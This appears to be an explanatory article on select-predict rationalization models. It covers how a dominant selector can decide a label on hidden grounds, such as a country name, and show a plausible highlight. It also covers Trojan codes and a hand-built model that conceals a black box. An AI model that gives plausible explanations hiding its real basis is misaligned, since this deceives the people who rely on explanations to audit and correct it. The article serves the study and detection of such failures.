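# Dominant selectors in select-predict models: when the highlight carries no information about the prediction

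## What is a select-predict model, and why is its highlight taken as an explanation?

A select-predict model is a machine-learning model that reaches its answer in two steps. The selector picks out part of the input, such as a few words of a review. The predictor then receives only that part and outputs the label. The selected part is the highlight, and developers show it to users as the explanation of the prediction. Much of the literature calls the highlight a "rationale" and the approach "rationalization".

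Ordinary neural networks turn a text into a label without indicating which words mattered. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) proposed the select-predict design for text to address this, and gave medicine as a field where people need to check the basis of a prediction before they act on it. A highlight seems to offer an easy way to check, but it does so only if the decision comes from the highlighted words. This condition fails when the model has a dominant selector, which makes the decision itself and picks a highlight that will lead the predictor to the same answer.

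### The two components

Suppose a model labels reviews positive or negative, and its input x is the list of six words in the review "The soup was cold and bland". The selector s reads all six words and outputs a mask h = s(x), with a 1 for each word to keep and a 0 for each word to drop. If the mask is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1), the selector keeps "cold" and "bland".

The symbol ⊙ stands for multiplication entry by entry. Inside the model each word is a list of numbers, so multiplying it by 1 leaves it as it was and multiplying it by 0 turns it into zeros, which amounts to a blank. The result, h ⊙ x, is (–, –, –, cold, –, bland). The predictor g takes this as its input and outputs "negative". Written in one line, the whole model is

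f(x) = g(s(x) ⊙ x).

Some versions use a reserved symbol instead of zeros. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) requires that this symbol never occur in real input. Both kinds of masking keep the blanks in place, so the predictor receives the two selected words and their positions, fourth and sixth. The complement is what the selector leaves out, here (The, soup, was, –, and, –).

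### How the two learn together

Lei and colleagues gave their model no examples of good highlights. It had only texts and labels, and they trained both components jointly to make the following cost small, averaged over the training data:

L(g(h ⊙ x), y) + λ₁ Σ hₜ + λ₂ Σ |hₜ − hₜ₋₁|.

The first term is the prediction loss, which measures how far the predictor's output is from the correct label y. The second counts the selected words. The third counts the places where the mask switches between 0 and 1, so it penalises fragmentation. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much brevity and continuity matter relative to accuracy. In the soup review, the mask that keeps "cold" and "bland" selects two words and switches three times, so with both weights at 1 its penalty is 5. The mask that keeps "cold and bland" selects three words but switches only once, so its penalty is 4, and the penalties favour the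 unbroken phrase.

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) point out in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* that without the penalties, nothing stops the selector from keeping the whole text, which would leave an ordinary classifier. Later versions mostly adjust the length term. For instance, in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) penalise the selector for keeping either more or less than a target share of the text.

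A yes/no choice is hard to train because neural networks learn by small adjustments along a gradient, and a value that must be 0 or 1 can't be adjusted slightly. Lei and colleagues used a policy-gradient method called REINFORCE. They had the selector output probabilities, sampled a few masks for each text, and made the masks with lower loss more probable. Bastings and colleagues used a continuous relaxation, in which mask entries can take any value from 0 to 1 but are often exactly 0 or 1, and gradients can pass through them.

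Both groups tested their models on beer reviews that rated appearance, smell and palate separately. For about a thousand reviews, annotators had marked which sentences discussed which aspect. When Lei and colleagues trained a model to predict the appearance rating, it selected 14% of the words, and 96.3% of those were in sentences about appearance. A baseline that picked words by attention weight (a score for how strongly a network draws on each word) reached 80.6%. Bastings and colleagues raised the figure for appearance to 98.1%, and for palate from 80.2% to 89.8%. These are good numbers, but they only measure whether the selected words are on topic, not how the model used them.

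### Beyond text

The same two components soon appeared outside text classification, in research on selecting the important features of each input. *Learning to Explain* (L2X), by Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), selects a fixed number k of features, such as pixels or columns of a table. *INVASE*, by Yoon, Jordon and Schaar, lets the number vary, so it might select three features from one patient's record and ten from another's. It also adds a third network, a baseline, to help train the selector. Jethani and colleagues show that both methods fit one objective, the prediction loss on the masked input plus a limit on how much the selector may keep, which is the cost above without its fragmentation term. They list uses from marking the salient regions of images to identifying the features behind a prediction of a patient's death.

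Select-predict models also exist among graph neural networks, which classify objects made of nodes and edges, such as molecules. *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes an extractor that scores the nodes or edges and keeps a subgraph, and a classifier that predicts from that subgraph. The paper's formula, f(G) = g(e(G)), is the select-predict formula with a graph G in place of the text and an extractor e in place of the selector.

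Different papers use the highlight to explain different things. In a text classifier like the one Lei and colleagues built, it is supposed to explain the classifier's own decision. L2X can be used to explain a separate, already trained model by selecting the features most informative about that model's output. Liu and colleagues see rationalization as a way to learn about the data, by finding the part of a text that accounts for its label regardless of the model. A highlight could serve one of these purposes well and another badly.

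### What makes a highlight informative

Chen and colleagues use information theory to state the selector's goal, and much of the later analysis uses it too, so a few of its concepts are useful here.

Entropy, written H(Y), is the average uncertainty about a label Y, in bits. If half of all reviews are negative, the entropy of the label is 1 bit. If 90% are negative, it is about 0.47 bits, because guessing "negative" is usually correct. H(Y|Z) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after learning Z.

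Mutual information, I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z), is how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about Y. Suppose that half of all reviews are negative and half contain the word "bland", and that 90% of reviews with the word are negative, compared with 10% of those without it. Knowing whether the word occurs reduces uncertainty about the label from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

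Two things are conditionally independent given a third if, once we know the third, learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. Suppose 90% of restaurant A's reviews are negative and 80% mention soup, while for restaurant B the figures are 10% and 20%. Within each restaurant, reviews that mention soup are as likely to be negative as those that don't. If we pool equal numbers of reviews from each restaurant, a mention of soup raises the chance that a review is negative from 50% to 74%. But if we already know that the review is of restaurant A, the chance is 90% whether or not it mentions soup.

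Conditioning can also make independent variables dependent. Two fair coins tossed separately share 0 bits of information, but once someone reveals whether they match, either coin determines the other, and they share 1 bit. Liu and colleagues build on this point when they argue that a pattern unrelated to the label in the data can become related to it in the highlights that a particular selector produces.

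Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct label. Liu and colleagues explain that the lowest cross-entropy any predictor can reach from a highlight Z is H(Y|Z), the entropy of the label Y given Z. The label's overall entropy, H(Y), depends only on the data, so minimising the loss amounts to searching for the highlight that shares the most mutual information with the label.

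Two standard requirements for a highlight are sufficiency and comprehensiveness. *Sufficiency* means that the highlight alone predicts the label as well as the whole input does. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) writes this as p(Y|R) = p(Y|X), where R is the highlight and X is the input. *Comprehensiveness* means that the complement, the rest of the input, holds little information about the label. The paper requires uncertainty about the label to be higher given the complement than given the highlight, by at least a set margin. In the soup review, "cold" alone might well be sufficient, but it would hardly be comprehensive, because "bland" is still in the complement.

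*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, turned both ideas into scores. The sufficiency score is the model's probability for its predicted label on the full text minus its probability for that label on the highlight alone, so lower is better. The comprehensiveness score instead subtracts the probability on the text with the highlight removed, so higher is better. If a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 on the full review, 0.93 on the highlight and 0.40 on the rest, the scores are 0.02 and 0.55. These scores describe how one model behaves, whereas the conditions in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* concern what an ideal predictor could learn about the label from the text.

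A short and sufficient highlight can still reveal little about the rule behind a decision. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) proved that, for graph models with perfect accuracy and strict yes/no selection, several common training objectives reach their minimum exactly when the extractor returns the smallest subgraph that preserves the label. For example, one classifier might accept any graph with at least one edge, and another only graphs in which every node has an edge. For every graph that both accept, any single edge is a smallest such subgraph, so a user who saw only these explanations could not tell the two classifiers apart.

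### The argument for faithfulness, and its gap

An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately describes how the model reached its prediction. It is *plausible* if people find it convincing, or if it resembles what people would have highlighted themselves. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) stresses that an explanation can have either property without the other. It gives the example of a model with an added component that learns to write out reasons from reasons that people wrote. The component's output may be persuasive, but nothing ties it to the computation that produced the label. The beer-review percentages above are evidence of plausibility.

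The argument that highlights are faithful rests on the model's architecture. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this architecture with the older practice of colouring words by attention weight. In a modern language network, each word's internal representation already includes information from the surrounding words, so a high weight on "cold" may reflect "soup" or anything else in the sentence. A select-predict model removes the other words before the predictor begins. However complicated the predictor is, it can only have used the highlight, since "this was the only text available to the predictor". Liu and colleagues call this guarantee that unselected input contributes nothing to the prediction "certification of exclusion". It holds only if the predictor processes the selected words from scratch. If the predictor reused the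 selector's internal representations of those words, it would also receive information from the rest of the text.

Jain and colleagues also changed the training. In their system, FRESH, a first model learns the task from full texts and is used only to score the words. The selector keeps the high-scoring words as a snippet, and a separate predictor then learns from the snippets alone. They argue that the scores need not be faithful to the first model, because the snippets are still faithful to the predictor.

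The argument is sound for the predictor g, but the user relies on the whole model f, which includes a selector that reads the full text. Suppose "soup" is changed to "gazpacho" in the example review. If the mask stays fixed, the predictor receives the same two words and its output cannot change. But the selector runs again on the new text. Since gazpacho is supposed to be cold, the selector might now keep only "bland", or different words, and the prediction could change. The word "soup" was never in the highlight, yet it helped determine which words were. The guarantee that excluded words cannot affect the prediction holds only for a given mask, and it does not cover why the selector chose that mask.

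For years the field mostly counted a highlight as faithful if the highlighted text was provably the predictor's only input, a convention that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe and criticise in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. DeYoung and colleagues followed it in their benchmark. They regarded models with strict yes/no selection as "inherently faithful", so they did not compute sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores for them and reported only task performance and agreement with human highlights. A selector that chose the label first and then picked words that people find sensible would have done well on both measures.

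## How can the selector make the decision itself?

The selector reads the whole input and is trained jointly with the predictor on the same labels, so it can learn to classify the text on its own.

A selector that makes the decision itself is what Jacovi and Goldberg call a *dominant selector*. In their account, the selector chooses a label based on one part of the input, span A, then passes on another part, span B, that will lead the predictor to the same label. The user sees only span B, which may look like a good reason for the decision even though the decision came from span A.

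Their example is a made-up film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The model wrongly labels it negative. Suppose "Iran" is a more reliable sign of a negative review than "disappointed", because people also write "not disappointed". The selector classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" (span A) but highlights "disappointed" (span B). If the review said "Hawaii" instead of "Iran", the model would output "positive".

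This explanation works only if the selector has a reason to highlight the weaker clue. In the example, the selector has also learned to imitate highlights that people marked, and people avoid citing a country's name to justify a rating because it would look prejudiced. Training therefore favours a selector that uses the country to decide but highlights something more respectable.

A select-predict model with a dominant selector follows what Jacovi and Goldberg call a "predict-select-predict" chain, in which the selector makes a hidden first prediction before choosing the highlight. The predictor still receives only "disappointed", so the guarantee about its input holds. But its output repeats the selector's decision, and the highlight explains only that repetition.

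*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* describes a design with this chain explicitly built in. In its "introspective" selector, an ordinary classifier first labels the full text, and the selector receives that label along with the words. The aim was better accuracy, but the paper acknowledges the danger that once the classifier is accurate, the selector only has to convey the classifier's label to the predictor. A standard selector has no separate classifier, but a large enough network can learn the same computation.

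### Why a poor clue becomes a good one

Even if "disappointed" is a poor clue, a predictor that sees nothing else can avoid many mistakes. It receives the word only from texts where the selector highlighted it, rather than from a random sample of texts that contain it, and the selector's choice depended on span A.

An example adapted from the film review, with invented figures, shows how large the effect can be. There are 1,000 reviews, and all contain both "interesting" and "disappointed". Half name Iran and half name Hawaii. Negative reviews make up 90% of the Iran half and 10% of the Hawaii half. The selector highlights "disappointed" whenever a review names Iran and "interesting" whenever it names Hawaii.

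| Word | Reviews that contain it | Negative among these | Reviews where the selector highlights it | Negative among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| disappointed | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 500 | 450 (90%) |
| interesting | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 500 | 50 (10%) |

Every review contains both "disappointed" and "interesting", so finding either word in a text leaves the chance of a negative label at 50%. But the predictor trains on highlights, where "disappointed" comes with a negative label nine times in ten, so it learns to output "negative" for "disappointed" and "positive" for "interesting". It is right in 900 cases out of 1,000, as often as a classifier given the name of the country.

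The presence of "disappointed" in a review has 0 bits of mutual information with the label, while the highlight has about 0.53 bits. All of that information comes from the country, because the country alone determines which word the selector highlights.

Liu and colleagues describe the general point in terms of conditional probability. A predictor learns from pairs of highlights and labels produced by one particular selector, g, so it learns P(Y|Z, g), the probability of the label Y given both the highlight Z and that selector. They argue that earlier work overlooked the difference between this and P(Y|Z), the probability given the selected content alone. In the film example, the chance of a negative label given "disappointed" is 90% if we also condition on the selector and 50% if we condition only on the word.

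The meaning of the words contributes nothing to the accuracy. Suppose the selector swapped the words, highlighting "interesting" for Iran and "disappointed" for Hawaii. A predictor trained alongside it would learn that "interesting" indicates a negative review and would still be right 90% of the time, though people would find the highlights less convincing.

It is also better at misleading them about errors. The model labels 50 positive Iran reviews as negative, each time with "disappointed" as the highlight. A developer who trusted the highlights would conclude that the predictor gives that word too much weight, and might add training examples that contain "not disappointed". The model could easily still depend on the country after this repair. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an incentive for the model to "lie" and pass off its bias as innocent overfitting. This can happen without any intention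 to deceive, because in their example the labels reward attention to the country and the human highlights reward leaving it out of the highlight.

### Highlights that look reasonable

In the worked example, span B is useless as a clue until the selector gets involved. It can also be a fair clue that the selector turns into a perfect one. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, describe film reviews in which people also mention their day. Three of the possible reviews are:

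- "My day was terrible, but the movie was good."
- "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great."
- "The movie was terrible, but the day was not great."

The fourth word is "terrible" in all three reviews, but only the last two are negative about the film. If the three are equally common, a predictor that was always given "terrible" in fourth place could do no better than predict "negative" every time and be right two times out of three. Now suppose the selector classifies the reviewer's opinion of the film, then highlights "good" if it is favourable and "terrible" otherwise. The predictor can then be right every time. For the review with the terrible day and the film that was "not great", a user would find the highlighted "terrible" a convincing reason for a negative label, even though the word describes the day and the selector based its decision on "not great".

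Jacovi and Goldberg's other example is a long Amazon review of a book holder. The reviewer calls it nice, strong and big enough for heavy textbooks, but a little too expensive for a piece of plastic, with clamps that tend to fall off. They imagine two models that both label the review positive. One highlights only the word "nice", and the other highlights passages that together summarize the review.

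The one-word highlight is easier to understand but much less useful. A predictor that receives only "nice" can't weigh the sturdiness against the price and the clamps. Any weighing must have happened in the selector, which left the predictor with a word that would almost certainly lead to a "positive" prediction.

This matters when a user wants to dispute the decision. Suppose someone claims that the product's sturdiness played no part in it. If the highlight is "nice", the claim can't be checked, because any of the unselected words may have influenced the selector. If the highlight is the summary, Jacovi and Goldberg write that the claim "appears to be safer". They are right to be cautious, because although a longer highlight makes it possible for the predictor to do some weighing of its own, the selector could still have settled on a label first and then chosen passages that read like a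 summary.

### Trojan explanations

In the book-holder example, the predictor presumably interprets "nice" as a reader would. But a predictor doesn't have to use the content of a highlight at all. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* describes a case in which the selector highlights only the first word of a text for one class and only the last word for the other.

Suppose the selector highlights the first word of a negative review and the last word of a positive one. It highlights "The" in "The soup was cold and bland" and "bland" in "Nothing I ate was bland". The predictor can then output the label by checking which end of the text is not blank. As the paper points out, such a highlight is sufficient, provided that the full text settles the label, and it is only one word long. But it doesn't validly explain the prediction. The paper calls this *degeneration*, the use of trivial information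 such as punctuation or position to signal the label. It argues that, in theory, this can happen in any jointly trained select-predict model whose selector can predict the label accurately.

Jacovi and Goldberg use a broader term, *Trojan explanation*, for a highlight that carries information about the label in a form the reader does not expect. They describe three kinds.

In a **mask signal**, the mask alone encodes the label, and the selected text is irrelevant. The selector can use the first-word/last-word code, for example, or select more than half of the words for one class and less than half for the other. Many such codes are possible because even a six-word review has 2⁶ = 64 possible masks, and each extra word doubles the number. Jethani and colleagues describe the mask as an index that the predictor can use to look up a set of class probabilities, so the code can also convey the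 selector's confidence. In a text of 100 words, the position of a single highlighted word could stand for any of 100 different probabilities.

The same thing can happen with a table of patient data. Puli and colleagues imagine a method that explains whether a patient has bacterial pneumonia or a common cold. It processes all the symptoms and laboratory values, then selects the patient's height if pneumonia is likely and hair colour if it is not. Neither feature has any bearing on the diagnosis, but a predictor that relies on which feature it receives can be as accurate as one given the full record.

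An **arbitrary token code** uses the selected words or characters, but through a mapping that means nothing to the user. Commas might stand for one class and full stops for another, or the number of capital letters might carry the label. Liu and colleagues show a beer review for which a trained model selected a single full stop and predicted a positive rating for appearance. They say that they picked a striking case. Their explanation, which parallels the film example, is that full stops are as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, but the selector picks them only in positive ones, so the predictor learns to treat them as a sign of a positive rating.

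Such a code can look reasonable. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* reports a model that tended to select colour words when predicting the label for a beer's appearance. Most of these reviews begin with the colour, so a selector could assign some colours to the positive label and others to the negative one. A user might find nothing wrong with "yellow" as a highlight, because colour is relevant to appearance. The paper treats the pattern only as a clue to degeneration, which seems right, since some drinkers may dislike yellow beer.

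The selector can signal one class, the **default class**, by omission. If it highlights evidence only for the other classes, the predictor can output the default class whenever it receives no such evidence. A highlight for the default class then contains nothing that supports it.

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) studies a closely related signal under the name "information leakage". In one example, a shop sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25°C. The selector can show the predictor the temperature on cold days and blank it on warm ones, and the predictor can learn that a blank means a warm day. The predictions stay accurate and the selector uses fewer inputs, but on every warm day the explanation leaves out the temperature, the one input that determined the sales.

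Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that no list of Trojans can be complete. Whether a signal is unexpected depends on the user, the task and the model, and two networks might arrive at any of an unlimited number of codes. The usual standard of faithfulness does not exclude Trojans either, because even in the first-word/last-word case the highlighted text was the predictor's only input.

### How Trojans and dominant selectors differ

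Jacovi and Goldberg treat the two failures as separate. A Trojan highlight has some explanatory power, but the user misunderstands it. Anyone who knew that a first word stands for "negative" could see exactly how the predictor arrived at its output. A dominant selector's highlight has no such hidden meaning. The predictor may use "disappointed" just as the user supposes, but knowing this does not lead the user to "Iran". They also attribute Trojans to the two components communicating through the highlight in an unintended way, and dominant selectors to the highlight being chosen in an unintended way.

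The boundary between dominant selectors and Trojans is not sharp. A selector that uses the first-word/last-word code has already classified the text, so the model has both a dominant selector and a Trojan. Knowing the code would explain the predictor's step but not the selector's reasons. The film example also becomes a Trojan if the two words are swapped, so that "interesting" stands for a negative review. The rest of the model stays the same, including its accuracy and its reliance on the country.

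A Trojan can, in principle, occur without a dominant selector. Suppose a selector highlights every opinion word in a review, whatever the label, and unhappy customers use more of these words. The predictor could ignore what the words mean and base its prediction on how many there are. The user would misread the highlight even though the selector had made no decision about the label.

The distinction between Trojans and dominant selectors is most useful for judging what a user is likely to notice. Jacovi and Goldberg say that Trojans are "by default implausible", and a full stop given as the reason for a good rating makes users suspicious. They may even distrust a prediction that the model reached on reasonable grounds. A highlight such as "disappointed" doesn't raise this suspicion, so a dominant selector is harder to spot than a Trojan.

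### Building the failure on purpose

In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2022) show how to build a model that fails in this way. They begin with an ordinary black-box classifier, c′, which labels the sentiment of full texts. They then define a selector, s′, that highlights the first word of the text if c′ outputs "positive" and the first two words if c′ outputs "negative". Finally, they train a predictor, c, to predict the output of c′ from the highlight.

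The predictor only has to tell one word from two, so the complete model c′ → s′ → c should be as accurate as c′, which sees the whole text. The code is also more robust than the first-word/last-word code. It would still work if a developer deleted the blanks to hide word positions from the predictor, because the number of words would still be visible.

Nobody would accept these highlights as explanations, so Zheng and colleagues change the rule to hide the problem. The selector now picks the three most positive words if c′ outputs "positive" and the three most negative words if it outputs "negative". It ranks words by how close their embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them) are to the embeddings of words on a fixed list.

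Suppose an invented review says, "The soup was cold, salty and bland, but the staff were kind, quick and generous." The user might see "cold", "salty" and "bland" highlighted if c′ outputs "negative", or "kind", "quick" and "generous" if it outputs "positive". Either highlight looks like a sound basis for the prediction, but neither shows how c′ weighed the food against the service, or whether it used them at all, since it could have based its decision on the length of the review.

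At this stage an inspector could still find c′ in front of the selector. The last step removes it by distillation, which means training one network to reproduce the behaviour of another. A single new selector, s, learns to output the masks that c′ and s′ produce together. The resulting model, s → c, has the same form as any other select-predict model. Its highlights are sensible sentiment words, but the selector now contains the black box that makes the decisions.

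Requiring more comprehensive highlights would not necessarily help. Zheng and colleagues note that a selector could highlight all the relevant phrases and still include the first one or two words as a cue, and the predictor would use only that cue. The other phrases would help disguise it.

This model was built by hand, with a separate training target at each stage. It proves that a select-predict model can be accurate, have plausible highlights and still hide its decision, but it does not show that ordinary training produces such models. Zheng and colleagues argue that a sufficiently flexible selector could learn the combination of c′ and s′ implicitly and then control what the predictor learns, but that claim needs evidence from models trained in the ordinary way.

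They trace Trojans and dominant selectors to one cause, a selector that nobody understands. If people could follow its reasoning, they would see that it classifies the text before selecting anything, and they would reject it. If they can't, accepting the highlight is hardly different from accepting the output of an ordinary network.

They compare the highlight with the internal representation that an image classifier passes to its final layer. That representation also condenses the input, and similar images lie close together in it. People seldom offer it as an explanation, because a black box produced it. A black box also chooses the highlight, even though the highlight consists of readable words.

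In their view, a selector should be an "unbiased evidence collector" that gathers the evidence for each class and leaves the predictor to weigh it. For the review of the soup and the staff, it would give the predictor both the complaints and the compliments. But to verify that a selector works this way, someone would again have to understand the selector.

Jacovi and Goldberg also blame both failures on hidden decisions in the selector, but they think developers made an earlier mistake by never specifying what a highlight is meant to convey. Without that specification, nothing in the model's design counts as a violation, so developers had no grounds for ruling out a dominant selector. Opacity alone does not make a selector dominant, since an opaque selector might happen to collect evidence fairly, but it prevents users from telling whether a selector is fair or dominant.

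## How can an uninformative highlight be defined precisely?

In the example of the Iran and Hawaii film reviews, the words "disappointed" and "interesting" give no information about the rating by themselves, but the selector's choice between them predicts it 90% of the time. Jethani and colleagues described selectors that "encode" predictions in their choices, but didn't give a general definition of encoding. Puli and colleagues later defined a highlight as encoding if knowing that the selector chose this part of the input gives information about the label beyond what the part's content provides.

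### The two facts in a highlight

Let v be a mask, such as the one that keeps only the fourth word, and let xᵥ be the part of the input x that v keeps. A highlight consists of a mask v and the value a that xᵥ takes. Let Eᵥ be 1 if the selector chooses v, that is, if s(x) = v, and 0 otherwise.

A reader who sees the highlight (v, a) learns two facts: the input has the values a in those places, and the selector chose v. In the other direction, the two facts together determine the highlight. The inputs with highlight (v, a) are therefore exactly those that satisfy both conditions:

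{x : the highlight is (v, a)} = {x : xᵥ = a} ∩ {x : s(x) = v}.

Since both sides contain the same inputs, the label has the same distribution on both:

P(Y | highlight (v, a)) = P(Y | xᵥ = a, Eᵥ = 1).

A predictor trained on highlights learns this probability. A reader who relies on the highlight's content instead estimates P(Y | xᵥ = a), which covers every input with those values in those positions, including inputs for which the selector chose a different part.

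A selector *encodes* if, for a set of highlights with positive probability, the label Y still depends on Eᵥ once we know that xᵥ = a. Requiring positive probability excludes highlights that never occur.

Suppose that all 1,000 film reviews have "disappointed" at one fixed position and "interesting" at another. Let v be the mask that keeps only "disappointed". Then xᵥ is "disappointed" in every review, but 90% of the reviews with Eᵥ = 1 are negative, compared with 10% of those with Eᵥ = 0, so the selector encodes.

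Liu and colleagues focus on patterns that are independent of the label in the original data, like "disappointed" in this example. The definition of encoding also covers words that are already informative and become more so through selection.

### When readers can ignore the selector

If Y and Eᵥ are independent given xᵥ = a, then learning that Eᵥ = 1 changes nothing, and

P(Y | highlight (v, a)) = P(Y | xᵥ = a).

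Puli and colleagues call this property "what you see is what you get". Readers can take the highlight at face value without wondering why the selector chose it.

They also prove that encoding requires two conditions. First, the content of the highlight must leave some doubt about whether the selector would choose that part. Second, the label must have a different distribution when the selector chooses that part than when it doesn't.

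A selector that always highlights the same places fails the first condition because Eᵥ never varies. A selector fails the second if it relies on something irrelevant, such as choosing between "disappointed" and "interesting" by whether the review has an even number of letters. Readers couldn't predict that choice, but they would learn nothing about the rating from it.

A highlight that doesn't encode may still be useless. A selector that always keeps the first word will often show readers "The", and the predictor will do little better than guessing. The definition guarantees only that any accuracy the predictor achieves comes from the content of the highlights.

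### ENCODE-METER

To measure encoding, Puli and colleagues take the mutual information between Eᵥ and the label, given the content of the highlight, and average it over the highlights that the selector produces:

ENCODE-METER = average over highlights (v, a) of I(Eᵥ; Y | xᵥ = a).

They prove that this is zero exactly when the selector does not encode, and they use it as a penalty in STRIPE-X, their score for explanations. The average covers only the highlights that the selector produces, but each term covers all inputs that have the highlight's content in the same places, even those for which the selector chose a different highlight.

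In the film example, the label has an entropy of 1 bit given "disappointed". Also knowing whether the selector chose the word reduces this by 0.53 bits, to about 0.47 bits. The calculation for "interesting" gives the same result, so ENCODE-METER is 0.53 bits (0.37 nats), which is all the information the highlight carries about the label.

Mutual information is symmetric, so it also measures how much the label helps in guessing the selector's choice. Someone who knows only that a review contains "disappointed" has a 50% chance of guessing correctly whether the selector highlighted it. Someone who also knows the rating can be right 90% of the time. Puli and colleagues use this idea to estimate ENCODE-METER. They train a classifier to predict Eᵥ from the highlighted values, sometimes with the label and sometimes with a dummy value in its place, and measure how far the two predictions diverge.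 The estimate depends on how good the classifier is, so it can be higher or lower than the amount a real selector encodes.

### Three ways to encode

In *position-based encoding*, the selector conveys the label through which inputs it picks, and the values of those inputs are irrelevant. The selector that picks a patient's height to signal pneumonia and hair colour to signal a cold is an example. Knowing that a patient is 175 cm tall doesn't help to predict the diagnosis, but knowing that the selector picked height helps a great deal. Puli and colleagues check the definition on an image version, in which the selector shows the first pixel of a picture if it contains a dog and the second if it contains a cat. Both pixels are always background. If dogs and cats are equally common, the chance of a dog is 50% given only the first pixel's colour, 100% if the selector also chose that pixel, and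 0% if it did not. ENCODE-METER is then 1 bit, the maximum for a two-way label.

In *prediction-based encoding*, the selector first chooses a label and then selects content that indicates it. Formally, it selects the single input value that, taken alone, makes the chosen label most probable. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, built such a selector from word counts. For each word and label, they compared how often the word appears in texts with that label and in texts with other labels. Their selector takes only the prediction from an ordinary classifier, then highlights the words in the text most strongly associated with the predicted label.

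In the earlier example of three reviews, the selector that highlights "good" or "terrible" to match the reviewer's opinion of the film is of this type. The word "terrible" in fourth position leaves a two-in-three chance of a negative label, or about 0.92 bits of uncertainty, and the selector's choice removes all of it.

The highlight "good" does not encode, because only one of the reviews contains the word in that place and the selector always picks it there. ENCODE-METER averages the two cases, giving ⅔ × 0.92, or about 0.61 bits. So it can be safe to take some of a selector's highlights at face value but not others. For the same reason, Puli and colleagues' proof that prediction-based selectors encode holds only under certain conditions. One is that the highlighted value must not by itself determine whether the selector would choose it.

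In *marginal encoding*, the highlight leaves out an input that determines which other inputs matter. Jethani and colleagues call this a control-flow input and give the example of a model that predicts the risk of death for patients with chest pain. Troponin is a laboratory value that indicates heart injury. If it is abnormal, images of the heart help to assess the risk, but if it is normal, the pain may have another cause and a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector can use troponin to decide which image to pass on and then leave troponin out. A doctor would then see the heart scan highlighted, but not the troponin result that made it relevant. The same scan can imply different risks at different troponin levels, and the selector's choice of scan reveals whether troponin is normal or abnormal.

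Puli and colleagues tested one selector of each type on simulated data with five random bits. They fitted decision trees to 1,000 samples to see whether the highlighted bit revealed the selector's choice. The trees predicted the choice correctly 61% of the time for the position-based selector and 51% for the other two. The label's distribution also depended on the choice in all three cases, so all three selectors met both conditions for encoding.

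### An example with three bits

Marginal encoding is harder to recognise than the other two types because the highlighted content is real evidence. Puli and colleagues analyse an example whose input is three independent fair bits, a, b and c. With probability 0.9, the label equals a if c = 1 and b if c = 0. The selector shows a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, and never shows c.

Suppose the highlight is a = 1. Half the time c = 1, and the label is 1 with probability 0.9. The other half of the time, the label follows b, which is independent of a, so the probability is 0.5. Averaging over both values of c, the probability given only a = 1 is 0.7. But the selector shows a only when c = 1, so the probability given the complete highlight is 0.9.

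The selected bit therefore predicts the label with 70% accuracy by itself and 90% accuracy together with the fact of its selection. The entropy of the label is about 0.88 bits given the bit's value alone. Given the selector's choice as well, the entropy is 0.47 bits if the selector chose a and 1 bit if it chose b, for an average of 0.73. ENCODE-METER is the difference between 0.88 and 0.73, about 0.15 bits. Three other selectors for the same data make a useful comparison.

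| What the selector shows | Accuracy from the values alone | Accuracy from values and selection | ENCODE-METER |
|---|---|---|---|
| a if c = 1, b if c = 0 | 70% | 90% | 0.15 bits |
| always a | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| always c | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| c, with a if c = 1 or b if c = 0 | 90% | 90% | 0 |

The last selector fixes the first by showing one more bit, c. Readers can then tell which of the other bits it will show, so that choice gives them no further information. A limit of one bit per highlight would rule out this fix.

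In a version without noise, the inputs (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) have the labels 1 and 0. The selector shows that b is 1 for the first input and that a is 0 for the second. Only the hidden bit differs between the two inputs, and the selector never shows it, so the highlights can't explain why the labels differ.

### Why a telling mask is not enough

It might seem simpler to ask whether the mask predicts the label. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separated the information in a mask from the information in the pixel values, in order to study tests that delete pixels from images. If the blanks are recognisable, their formula, applied to a highlight, becomes

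I(Y; highlight) = I(Y; values | mask) + I(Y; mask).

They give the example of a classifier that reports whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A reasonable selector highlights the object, so the position of the highlight reveals the label. The mask is fully informative, yet this selector doesn't encode under Puli and colleagues' definition, because anyone who sees the object in the left half already knows the selector would choose that half.

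The three-bit example is the reverse. Its mask depends only on c, and the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for either value of c, so the mask has 0 bits of mutual information with the label. The selector still encodes, because the choice of bit is informative about the label once the value of the highlighted bit is known. A developer who tested for encoding by predicting labels from masks would wrongly flag the first selector and miss the second.

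### How encoding relates to Trojans and dominant selectors

Jacovi and Goldberg define a Trojan by what the user expects, and a dominant selector by which component makes the decision. The definition of encoding depends on neither. The two papers do not connect their categories, so this comparison is an inference from their definitions.

Position-based encoding corresponds to the mask signal, a Trojan that also involves a dominant selector. The default-class Trojan fits the definition too. In the ice-cream example, suppose temperature is the only input. On warm days the selector leaves the highlight empty, and that choice alone reveals that the shop sold ice cream.

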